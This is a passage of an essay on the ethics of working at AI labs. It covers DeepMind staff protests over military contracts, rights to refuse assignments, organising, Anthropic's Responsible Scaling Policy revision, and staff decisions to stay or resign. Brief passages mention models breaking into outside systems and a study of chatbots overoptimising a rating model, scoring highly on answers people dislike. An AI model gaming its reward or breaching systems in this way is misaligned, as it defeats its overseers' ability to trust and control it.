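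In February 2026 Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside the London office. Her last day at the company was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). By then she had decided that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said.

Liguori's views had also changed. In her farewell letter, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that rushing to release AI agents would "definitely be a net evil". Elmore's argument implies that a job at a lab will make people more comfortable with its work, but Liguori became much less comfortable. She was also spending time with union organisers and campaigners against Nimbus, colleagues who shared her doubts. They may have helped her keep her judgement,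 but they may also have pushed her views against the lab, since a group of activists can influence a newcomer too.

A right to refuse assignments would probably not have kept her at Google. Nobody is reported to have asked her to do military work. She came to see her own project on electrical grids as "building the nice face of the devil", because it made the company look good while other teams served armies. Refusing military assignments herself would not have resolved that complaint.

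### How a right to refuse would work

A right to refuse would help someone who objects to the assignment itself. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to adapt Gemini for a company that makes military drones, and the engineer says no. If the manager decides whether the objection qualifies, the right gives little protection, because the manager needs the work done. But if the decision is the engineer's alone, some people may claim moral objections to avoid dull projects. The obvious compromise is a panel that includes people from outside the engineer's chain of command, which the independent ethics body that the staff have demanded could appoint.

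The panel would also need a test. It could ask whether the engineer's objection is real, which is the test under Britain's Abortion Act 1967. If it asked whether the project is really wrong, it would be replacing the engineer's judgement with its own. Section 4 of the Act says that nobody has a duty, "whether by contract or by any statutory or other legal requirement", to participate in an abortion to which they have a conscientious objection. In a legal dispute, the person objecting has to prove that the objection is real, but not that abortion is wrong. Staff must still take part when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health.

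DeepMind could copy both parts. An engineer would have to show that the objection was sincere, perhaps by explaining it in writing and pointing to earlier statements or choices. The company could still require urgent work, such as fixing a security flaw that attackers were exploiting, even in a product the engineer objected to.

The harder problem is how far the right extends. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of two Catholic midwives in Glasgow who coordinated a labour ward and didn't want to delegate, supervise or support work on abortions. The court ruled that "participate" in the Abortion Act means taking part in a "hands-on" capacity, so the Act didn't excuse them from most of those duties. A similar rule would protect an engineer who connects Gemini to a drone, but not the much larger number who improve Gemini for everybody, including the Pentagon. If the right did cover them,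 they could refuse nearly all of the lab's main work and still expect a salary.

A workable clause might therefore cover work on a particular customer's project and any improvement the team makes mainly for that customer. To object, staff would also need to know who the customer was and how it would use their work, which Google might be unable to tell them on a classified contract.

When an employee refuses a project, the lab has to find them other work. This is fairly easy if 12 of 1,200 people refuse and hard if 500 do. Google might then have to abandon the project or move it to another country, so the individual right would act like a collective veto. A single refusal usually won't stop a project, because a colleague will do the work. Refusing keeps an engineer out of work they think is wrong, but to prevent the harm they will also need to persuade other people.

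Alternative work can also be a punishment. A researcher who declines a military project and is assigned to maintain old software for a year keeps her job but may miss the next promotion. In the earlier example, Ana would pay up to $50,000 to stay out of a project, but refusing carried a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million, an expected cost of $100,000. If a right to refuse cuts the chance of dismissal to 2 per cent, her expected cost falls to $20,000 and she refuses. But if she also sees a 30 per cent chance of missing a promotion worth $200,000, the expected cost rises to $80,000 and she takes the assignment.

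Quiet retaliation is difficult to prove. If DeepMind normally promotes 20 per cent of its researchers each year and 12 have refused a project, about two of those 12 should be promoted. Chance alone would leave all 12 unpromoted about 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), so even that result wouldn't prove retaliation. An auditor would need several years of records. Putting the burden of proof on the employer, as the European whistleblower directive does, would help more. Google would then have to explain why it had passed over somebody who had recently refused an assignment. The right to refuse work should also be part of each employee's contract, because courts don't normally enforce a British collective agreement on its own.

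French journalists have a right that would have suited Liguori better. Under article L7112-5 of France's Labour Code, a journalist can resign and still collect severance pay if the publication's character or orientation has changed markedly in a way that harms the journalist's honour, reputation or moral interests. The minimum is one month's pay for each year of service or part of a year. Liguori worked at DeepMind for about three years and five months, so she would have received at least four months' pay under the same rule.

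A French-style clause at DeepMind would make Google pay something when it abandons a principle that people relied on when they joined, such as its ban on weapons. It wouldn't require anyone to sort good assignments from bad ones. But four months' salary would do little for an employee like Ana, who would lose far more in unvested shares by leaving. To help her, the clause would have to cover shares too, and Google would resist such a clause much more strongly.

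### Scott Alexander's case for organising American labs

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that worried employees of American labs should organise and don't need an official union to do it. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which can be as few as two workers acting together over their conditions. A company may not dismiss workers for joining such a group, talking to its members or planning demands. It also may not dismiss them for striking over workplace conditions, though it may hire replacements during the strike and keep them afterwards.

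Alexander argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including the staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. The automation of AI research is another, because it threatens researchers' jobs. He suggests that a group start with automation, since the issue might attract colleagues who don't otherwise worry about AI.

Staff can strike over an issue unrelated to the workplace, but they lose their protection against dismissal. Alexander doesn't think that matters much, because top researchers are so hard to replace that a lab would negotiate with a dozen who threatened to walk out, even if they had no legal protection. In London, Steinhorn's sources similarly say that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it hasn't had layoffs in years.

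His most original proposal is that employees of rival labs make agreements with each other. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. If Sam Altman said that Anthropic would otherwise build one first, OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups made this promise, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one first. This would address the fear of less careful rivals that Jacob Coxon described among Anthropic's staff.

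Alexander acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could build the model anyway, and that his example may be only borderline legal. He says that negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny under competition law than negotiations between companies, but that officially recognised unions get more of this protection than informal groups. Recognised unions also have to limit their demands more closely to workplace conditions, so a group can't have both the strongest legal position and complete freedom over its demands.

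American law may also protect fewer people than his article implies. In *Eastex v. NLRB*, a 1978 case that HR NEWS cites, the Supreme Court held that political advocacy can be protected if it relates to employees' interests as employees, but a protest against selling AI to an army might not meet that test. The Act also excludes supervisors, which may exclude many of the most valuable researchers because they lead teams. The law may also work slowly. Employees whom Google dismissed over Project Nimbus complained to the National Labor Relations Board at the end of April 2024, and by late October 2026 nobody had publicly reported an outcome. Google says it dismissed only people directly involved in disrupting its offices.

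Those dismissals also show that a lab's dependence on its staff has limits. Google was willing to lose at least 28 people, and Alex Turner thought it would barely miss a hundred ordinary engineers. If he was right, a group's strength depends on whether the few researchers the lab can't replace will join. Those researchers can also most easily get what they want by asking individually.

Alexander urges employees to act soon, because AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely agrees that employees will lose their influence if they succeed in automating their own work. But the deadline also gives a company a reason to stall, since a lab that expects to need far fewer researchers in two years can offer talks now and refuse the union's demand later.

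Another objection is that organised employees might not use their power for safety. Many hold shares that would lose value if AI development paused, and a group that answers to its members will tend to fight for what most of them want, which could be more computing power or earlier share sales. The group could also become another source of pressure on individuals. An engineer who thinks a project is valuable may hesitate to say so if her colleagues have voted to boycott it. An individual right to refuse avoids that problem because it doesn't require the majority to agree.

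Few technology workers have experience of unions. In the US, according to figures Steinhorn cites, 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with 10 per cent of workers elsewhere. One DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic were becoming interested in organising, partly because they worried about how the company concentrates power.

### A letter that the employers endorsed

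More than 1,300 lab employees had already acted together without a union in July, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count, 267 of its 1,134 signers, or nearly 24 per cent, were anonymous. The 2024 Right to Warn letter had four signers who still worked at OpenAI, and all of them withheld their names. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but lab employees seem to have felt much safer signing the July letter.

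The employers' support probably explains part of the difference, and it makes the signatures harder to interpret. Suppose 600 employees at a lab agree with a letter, but half of them would sign it only if the company approved. The letter would get 600 signatures if the company endorsed it and 300 if the company opposed it. Somebody who sees only the 600 signatures can't tell how many of the signers would have defied the company.

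The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* may all have meant what they said. But the letter asked for tools that would also apply to competitors, which suits a lab that is afraid to slow down alone, and signing it didn't require anyone to turn down an assignment. The 600 Google employees who asked Sundar Pichai in April to refuse classified work took a greater risk, because they were opposing a deal their employer wanted. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously may also have seen a risk. Some may have signed before they knew their company would approve, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from the public or a future employer.

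An endorsed letter can still be useful to employees, because the company has publicly accepted its text. Alexander suggests that organised staff should hold the labs to the commitments they made in September, when *Pacing the Frontier* was attracting the most attention. Staff could demand, for example, that a lab hire independent evaluators by a fixed date and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's safety team had no organised staff behind it when the company failed to deliver the computing power it had promised. If a lab missed the date for its evaluators, the people who signed in July would have to decide whether to criticise it under their own names, and this time they couldn't expect the company's endorsement.

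## Anthropic staff: written conditions for leaving, and the choice to stay or resign

Before Zac Hatfield-Dodds started work at Anthropic, he wrote down the conditions under which he would quit. He added to them as new issues came up, and has published a sample. He would leave if he concluded that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, or if he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders. He would also leave if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the company's directors, without a good replacement. Finally, he would leave if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about it. That policy contains the company's rules for when to hold back a model that might cause a catastrophe.

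Some of his conditions are hard, meaning a particular event triggers them, and others are soft, meaning they depend on his best judgement. He hasn't said which of the four are which. The one about the trust is the closest to a hard condition, since everybody would know if Anthropic abolished it, though he would still have to judge the replacement. The one about whether Anthropic is bad for the world depends entirely on judgement. Hard conditions protect better against drift, because they leave less to a person whose standards may have changed, but soft ones can cover events that nobody anticipated.

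He also decided not to treat his pay, or the donations he has pledged, as a reason to stay or keep quiet. If the rule left out donations, someone like Ana, the engineer in the earlier example, could still tell herself that she was accepting a bad assignment for the sake of a charity. The rule excludes money as an argument, but it can't stop a large shareholding from affecting how someone reads the evidence. The experiments on advisers suggest that people notice only part of such an effect.

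Conditions like these are especially useful at Anthropic, because the mission itself is used to justify the pressure to move fast. When Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff to weigh revenue, they could see that revenue and safety were different things. At Anthropic, the case for moving fast is itself about safety: AI is dangerous, others will build it anyway, and so a careful company should be among the leaders. Anyone who objects to the speed can be told that slowing down would help a less careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. An employee who accepts that answer will find it hard to say when the work would stop being worth doing, unless they decided beforehand.

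### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. If a model reached a set threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards against misuse and theft. If they weren't ready, it would use stopgaps that gave the same assurance or, failing that, withdraw the model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until it could adequately protect that model from theft. Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such measures.

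The commitment had an exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved most of the demanding safeguards for future models into the second category, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

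| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards lag behind a model's abilities** | Use equivalent stopgaps or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | Publish the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them |
| **Rivals are less careful** | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and lobby for regulation | The strongest safeguards are recommendations to the industry |
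| **Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model** | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| **Who can change the policy** | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |
| **What ordinary staff see** | Summaries of reports on models and safeguards | Full Risk Reports, without redactions |

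Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. It also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public list of non-binding safety goals.

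Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since tests could show that a model was no longer clearly safe without showing that it was dangerous. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to provide the safeguards that the most powerful models would need. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

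Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wanted it partly to remove a pressure on employees' judgement. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that announcing a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

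### Whether the revision met one of the conditions

Critics asked Hatfield-Dodds why he didn't regard the revision as a wilful violation of the policy. He answered that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. He also thought the new version was better, because following the old one would not have led to good outcomes. A bad revision might have led him to conclude that Anthropic was harmful or its leaders untrustworthy, but this one didn't.

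He is right on the narrow question of procedure, since the old policy allowed the board to change it and nobody has shown that Anthropic skipped a step. The other half of his condition, about misleading the public, is harder to dismiss. One critic argued that most people had understood the policy as a promise not to do certain things, when it was a promise not to do them without first announcing a change of mind. Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding.

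There is good evidence that people did misunderstand the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear", and that anyone who missed them could hardly have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that he never claimed Anthropic couldn't change them.

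Karnofsky concedes much of this. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might, but accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Whether this met Hatfield-Dodds's condition depends on what he meant by misleading the public. Karnofsky comes close to admitting that Anthropic carelessly created a false impression, but the public record doesn't establish that it intended to deceive. Hatfield-Dodds's published wording doesn't settle whether carelessness is enough. Before the revision, another commenter had asked him whether the words "severe or willful" applied to misleading the public as well as to violations.

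Many of the critics didn't want Anthropic to go back to the old rules. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They preferred an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic would have dropped when it mattered, and they had never thought a pause was likely. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and other labs would behave, and that the new commitments still had some force.

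An employee could therefore reasonably stay after February. But someone who joined because of the promise to pause had lost their reason for joining, whether or not the company had broken a rule. A better condition for that person would have been "I will leave if Anthropic drops its commitment to pause", which the revision would clearly have met.

### Conditions that depend on the employer's document

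The weakness of Hatfield-Dodds's condition is that Anthropic can change what counts as a violation. Suppose an employee promises to leave if the company trains a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard "in violation of the policy". If the board removes the safeguard from the policy before the company trains the model without it, the condition isn't triggered, even though what the employee was worried about has happened.

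The exception for careless rivals changed in this way over several versions. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the third, Anthropic stopped promising most of the stronger safeguards. An employee who checked only whether the company had followed its amendment procedure could have answered yes each time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so the text that such a condition relies on is still changing.

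When pressed for examples, Hatfield-Dodds named some violations of version 3.0 that he would consider serious. They include knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers, and punishing somebody who reports a breach. Another would be releasing a model mainly on the grounds that rivals' models are just as dangerous, without the required approval from the board and the trust. These examples are much easier to apply than "severe or wilful violation". The new policy also helps staff apply them, since they can compare the full Risk Report with the public one. But if Anthropic removed the approval requirement, the last example would no longer be a violation.

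An employee can avoid this by copying the important sentences into the condition, with the date. But the copied rule may turn out to be a bad one, and Hatfield-Dodds would then have had to resign in February over a change he supported. A compromise is to require a written explanation, rather than a resignation, if the copied sentences are weakened. He would have had to explain to somebody outside Anthropic why the new text was better and what he would now refuse to accept. His replies to critics did some of this.

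A milder consequence also makes it easier to be honest about how severe a violation was. In Karnofsky's experience, Anthropic was under pressure to find that its models fell short of the thresholds because so much depended on the answer. Similarly, an employee who has promised to resign over a severe violation has a strong motive to call it minor, because admitting it was severe means losing a job, colleagues and perhaps a fortune. They have less reason to play down what happened if the first step is only to ask the board for an explanation. They could then commit to speaking publicly if the answer is poor, and to leaving if nothing changes.

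Hatfield-Dodds's condition about the trust has a similar gap, since it mentions only abolition. If the trust survived but never used its power, he would have to fall back on a soft condition. A critic argued that the trust had the legal power to choose most directors but seemed to have little influence in practice, since it had been slow to make appointments and its members had other jobs. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the power was real, that Anthropic could not take it away without the trust's consent, and that the trust also received reports before the company released a model.

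Some staff doubt that publishing conditions would achieve much. The blogger lovkush describes meeting a capabilities researcher from Anthropic at a party and suggesting that lab employees publish their red lines. The researcher expected people to copy and paste a meaningless statement with no consequences. lovkush then proposed a private conversation every six months about whether to stay. The researcher worried that it would feel like an inquisition but seemed to agree that it would be useful. lovkush admits to remembering the evening poorly, and one conversation is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff in general. But the researcher's objection is a good one against vague statements such as "I would leave if the company became irresponsible", which are easy to publish. If a researcher named a specific event and a date, other people could ask what the researcher had done about it.

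### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He believes Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important role in such a disaster, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

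He joined anyway, mainly because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. His argument has two parts. The first is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can test dangerous models, publish what it finds and support regulation with unusual credibility. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic making sacrifices that would cripple its business.

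The second part is that even if Anthropic does more harm than good, his own work there might still be worthwhile. He accepts that new employees should normally expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, so most people who help a harmful company will add to the harm. He thinks some jobs are exceptions, and gives the safety research of Hubinger and others at Anthropic as an example. This defence is plausible for somebody who can point to the work that makes their job an exception, but weak for an engineer whose job is to make the next model more powerful.

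Carlsmith also took precautions. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need permission to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely about AI, as long as he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company. If he can't do as much public writing as he wants, he will see that as a strong reason to leave. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see Anthropic's shares fall, and to stay in touch with people who hold other views. He refused to promise that his own views wouldn't move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to "admit that I messed up, and to leave".

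Someone can think an industry reckless and still believe that a particular job in it reduces the danger, so it was unfair of one reader to comment that the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. But almost none of his conditions for leaving are firm. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would, but he doesn't say what he would do if it didn't. He also expects that if he leaves, it will probably be for better work elsewhere. The essay is useful as a safeguard mainly because it records what he believed before he had colleagues and shares at Anthropic, so he and others can compare it with what he says later.

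### Two who resigned and two who stayed

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril". According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he said that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and mentioned bioterrorism among his concerns. He sounds sincere in warning that pressure exists even at a company founded to make AI safe, but the quoted remarks don't identify a decision he objected to, so they give outsiders nothing to investigate and Anthropic nothing specific to fix. Alex Turner's account of leaving DeepMind, by contrast, gave dates, names and the terms of a contract.

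Jacob Coxon criticised the labs more directly when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had worked on model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes for civilisation, while Anthropic's had and raced anyway. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

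Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Nolan reports that Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and that he puts the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that current methods can push a model towards better behaviour but can't be relied on to align it. Both men stayed at the company.

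Their statements show that a senior employee of Anthropic can describe the danger in very strong terms without resigning first. They are weaker evidence of independence from the employer, because Anthropic has always said that AI could be catastrophic, and its claim to be the right company to build it depends on people believing so. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan is more awkward for the company, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he and Marks are still acting on Anthropic's answer to the central question of whether to keep building, and of the three, only Coxon rejected it.

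Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that's accurate, long service at Anthropic doesn't make people complacent about AI in general. But many senior staff joined when the company was small and people applied mainly because they were worried about AI, so they may always have been the most concerned. A person can also stay very worried about AI and still approve each new project too readily.

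Coxon's warning was more convincing because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at the company, confirmed it. Readers might otherwise have dismissed him as a disappointed former employee. His resignation also drew attention to a concern that readers might have ignored as routine if only Hubinger and Marks had expressed it. If all three had left, nobody inside the company could have confirmed the warning.

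### What each side has to assume

The usual argument for staying is that the lab will replace anyone who resigns with somebody less worried about the risks. If worried people keep leaving, the company will gradually lose the staff most likely to object to a reckless plan or insist on publishing a frightening result. The usual reply is that staying gives the company skill and a good reputation, and that the same person could spend the time opposing the AI race from outside.

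The choice depends on the job, who would take it over and what the person would do next. Suppose a safety researcher prevents 6 units of expected harm in a year and causes 4, mostly by making the company's products more attractive, for a net effect of +2. An equally skilled but less careful replacement would prevent 3 and cause 4, for a net effect of −1. If the lab replaced her immediately, her resignation would leave the world 3 units worse off, so she should leave only for outside work that does more than 3 units of good. If the post stayed empty, the loss would be 2 units.

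An engineer who makes training more efficient might prevent 1 unit of harm by raising concerns and cause 6, for a net effect of −5. A slightly less able replacement with no concerns would prevent none and cause 5, which is also −5. If the lab replaces him, his departure makes no difference in itself, and any useful work outside is a reason to go. If it can't, his leaving prevents a net 5 units of harm, not counting any good he does elsewhere. Coxon's work was more like the engineer's, and Hubinger's and Marks's more like the safety researcher's, so all three may have made the right choice while agreeing about the danger.

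These numbers are invented, and real employees have to guess their own while having a strong personal stake in the answer. If the safety researcher prevents only 3 units of harm, she is no better than her replacement and should leave for almost any useful work. A researcher who wants to stay will be inclined to believe the figure is 6. An outsider who asks what she has changed at the company in the past year would help her estimate it more accurately.

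Those who argue for staying must assume that labs can easily find a replacement and that the replacement will be noticeably worse. Neither can be taken for granted. 80,000 Hours thinks labs are short of talent. If so, the post may stay empty or go to someone who does it less well, which would be a benefit on a team that makes models more powerful. Even if Anthropic fills Coxon's job with an engineer from OpenAI, OpenAI then has a vacancy, and the leading labs together still have one engineer fewer. If Anthropic fills a safety job with someone from a nonprofit, the nonprofit loses that person.

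They must also assume that worried employees behave differently from their colleagues when it matters. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a reckless plan, and it takes 30 objections to stop it. If 10 of the 40 resign and only 2 of their replacements would object, 32 objectors remain, which is still enough. A second round of the same kind leaves 24, which is too few. This is a serious argument against resigning one at a time. But if the 40 would have said nothing, or complained and then built the model, the lab loses no protection when they leave.

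Some evidence suggests that Anthropic responds to the concerns its staff share. On 30 November Amodei delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei says no incident forced the decision, and Scripps News notes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had just listed its shares. Defenders of the February revision can fairly say that Anthropic still slows down without a promise to pause. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that condition, though Amodei calls it substantial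 in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The delay doesn't show how much influence any individual had. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and several companies' models had broken into outside systems over the summer. An Anthropic employee who takes the delay as proof that staying works would need to know whether the company would have delayed without people like them.

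The case for leaving also rests on a weak assumption, that attention changes what companies or governments do. Coxon reached an enormous audience, but no one has traced a decision to his posts. Anthropic had said before he resigned that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, so its later steps may have had nothing to do with him. Resignations with a warning have also become fairly common, and each new one may attract less notice. Coxon objected to the whole AI race, which no single company can end. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement had a clearer result, because journalists could obtain the documents and OpenAI could withdraw the terms.

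People who stay also need to consider the credibility they lend their employer. Hubinger's confident defence of the old policy may have reassured people who were deciding whether to trust Anthropic or work there, and the company later gave up the commitment he had defended. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI, and that once it had, they relied on the policy instead. All of this could have happened without anybody lying. An employee can help protect others from the same disappointment by explaining how a promise could change, as well as what it currently requires.

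Researchers may have the most influence over AI companies before they take a job. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that when a few of them do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Amodei's claim also supports his own strategy. If he is right, however, the same kind of feedback would also influence Anthropic, and a researcher who turns it down because it dropped the commitment to pause should tell it so.

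Many employees who stay plan to leave later if things become bad enough. Amodei has made a similar promise for the whole company. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that this point may be hard to recognise. In May 2025 it strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An employee waiting for proof of danger could spend years in the same uncertainty. It would be safer to plan to leave unless there is good evidence of safety. For example, an employee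 could decide now to leave by the end of 2027 unless Anthropic has by then published a plan for aligning superintelligence that two named outside researchers consider adequate.

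## A proposed pledge not to work on capabilities

An employee who sets a deadline for leaving still has to decide which projects to accept before then. In 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed that safety staff at the labs sign a pledge not to work on capabilities. Before taking on any project, "even if it is billed as safety", signers would consider whether it does more good than harm, and decline it if it doesn't. They would acknowledge that capabilities work, or work that is safety only in name, may be an easier way to win promotion and colleagues' respect, and promise to resist those rewards. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose opinions on safety the signer respects, so that they can criticise the signer's plans.

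Gao believes that some safety work at labs does good but the average project probably does harm. Gao also thinks that telling the helpful projects from the harmful ones takes a lot of thought. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic about safety research at labs.

The ban on capabilities work and the check on each project exclude different work. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has written that a worldwide halt to such work for a few decades would be a substantial improvement, but thinks the job is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence. That work would pass the check, at least in the employee's own opinion, but the ban would still exclude it. The check is meant to exclude projects that the ban misses because somebody has labelled them safety.

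Gao has never signed such a pledge but reports following roughly these rules for all five years at OpenAI, and intends to continue. At least one researcher has therefore managed to turn down capabilities work at a lab under heavy commercial pressure and keep the job. But this is Gao's own account, and Gao decided which projects counted as capabilities work. Gao also doesn't mention how the refusals affected pay or promotion. People who tried the same thing and failed are harder to find. If ten researchers adopted these rules, and each had an 80 per cent chance every year of keeping both the job and the resolve, about three would be left after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and all three could truthfully say that it worked. Gao also did this without a pledge, so the example doesn't show that signing one would help anybody else.

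### Where the line falls

Gao says the pledge would have ruled out working directly on improving RLHF, the method of training models on people's ratings. Gao had many opportunities to do such work and took none.

Gao did study how RLHF goes wrong. The rating model, which predicts what people will like, is imperfect, so a chatbot trained hard enough on its scores will find answers that score highly but that people don't like. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a 2022 paper, Gao and two colleagues used a large rating model as a stand-in for people, trained other models to imitate it, and optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the stand-in's score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one an imitation scored highest, the stand-in's score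 roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 8 when d is 4 and returns to zero when d is 8.

Gao allows this project because it focused on how to study the problem, not on improving RLHF in general. A strict critic could object that a product team can use the formula to stop at d = 4 and ship a better chatbot. The paper also found that larger rating models hold up better, which helps a company decide what to train. In Gao's defence, the same results suggest that a much more powerful model might satisfy its training and still behave in ways nobody wants, and a lab needs to know this whether or not it sells products.

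The pledge would forbid writing rules for how a model behaves. Gao names OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and work on making assistants "helpful, honest and harmless". Many safety researchers would dispute this, since rules about weapons or human oversight are meant to prevent harm. But the Model Spec also makes ChatGPT more consistent and pleasant to use, which helps to sell it. As Gao reads it, the pledge might have barred Andrea Vallone from her work at OpenAI on protecting vulnerable users.

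### Objections to the rules

One critic argued that the pledge would make people sacrifice a lot of safety to avoid a little capability, because anyone can see when a project makes models more capable, while its contribution to safety is hard to see. An opponent of lab work answered that RLHF had a visible benefit to safety and still sped up the race. The critic replied that future alignment methods would also do both. In the critic's view, researchers can't make real progress without working on the systems that labs build, so people who refuse to work on capabilities will have no influence on whether those systems are safe. The opponent agreed that avoiding capabilities work means avoiding safety work too, but concluded that the world should slow both down.

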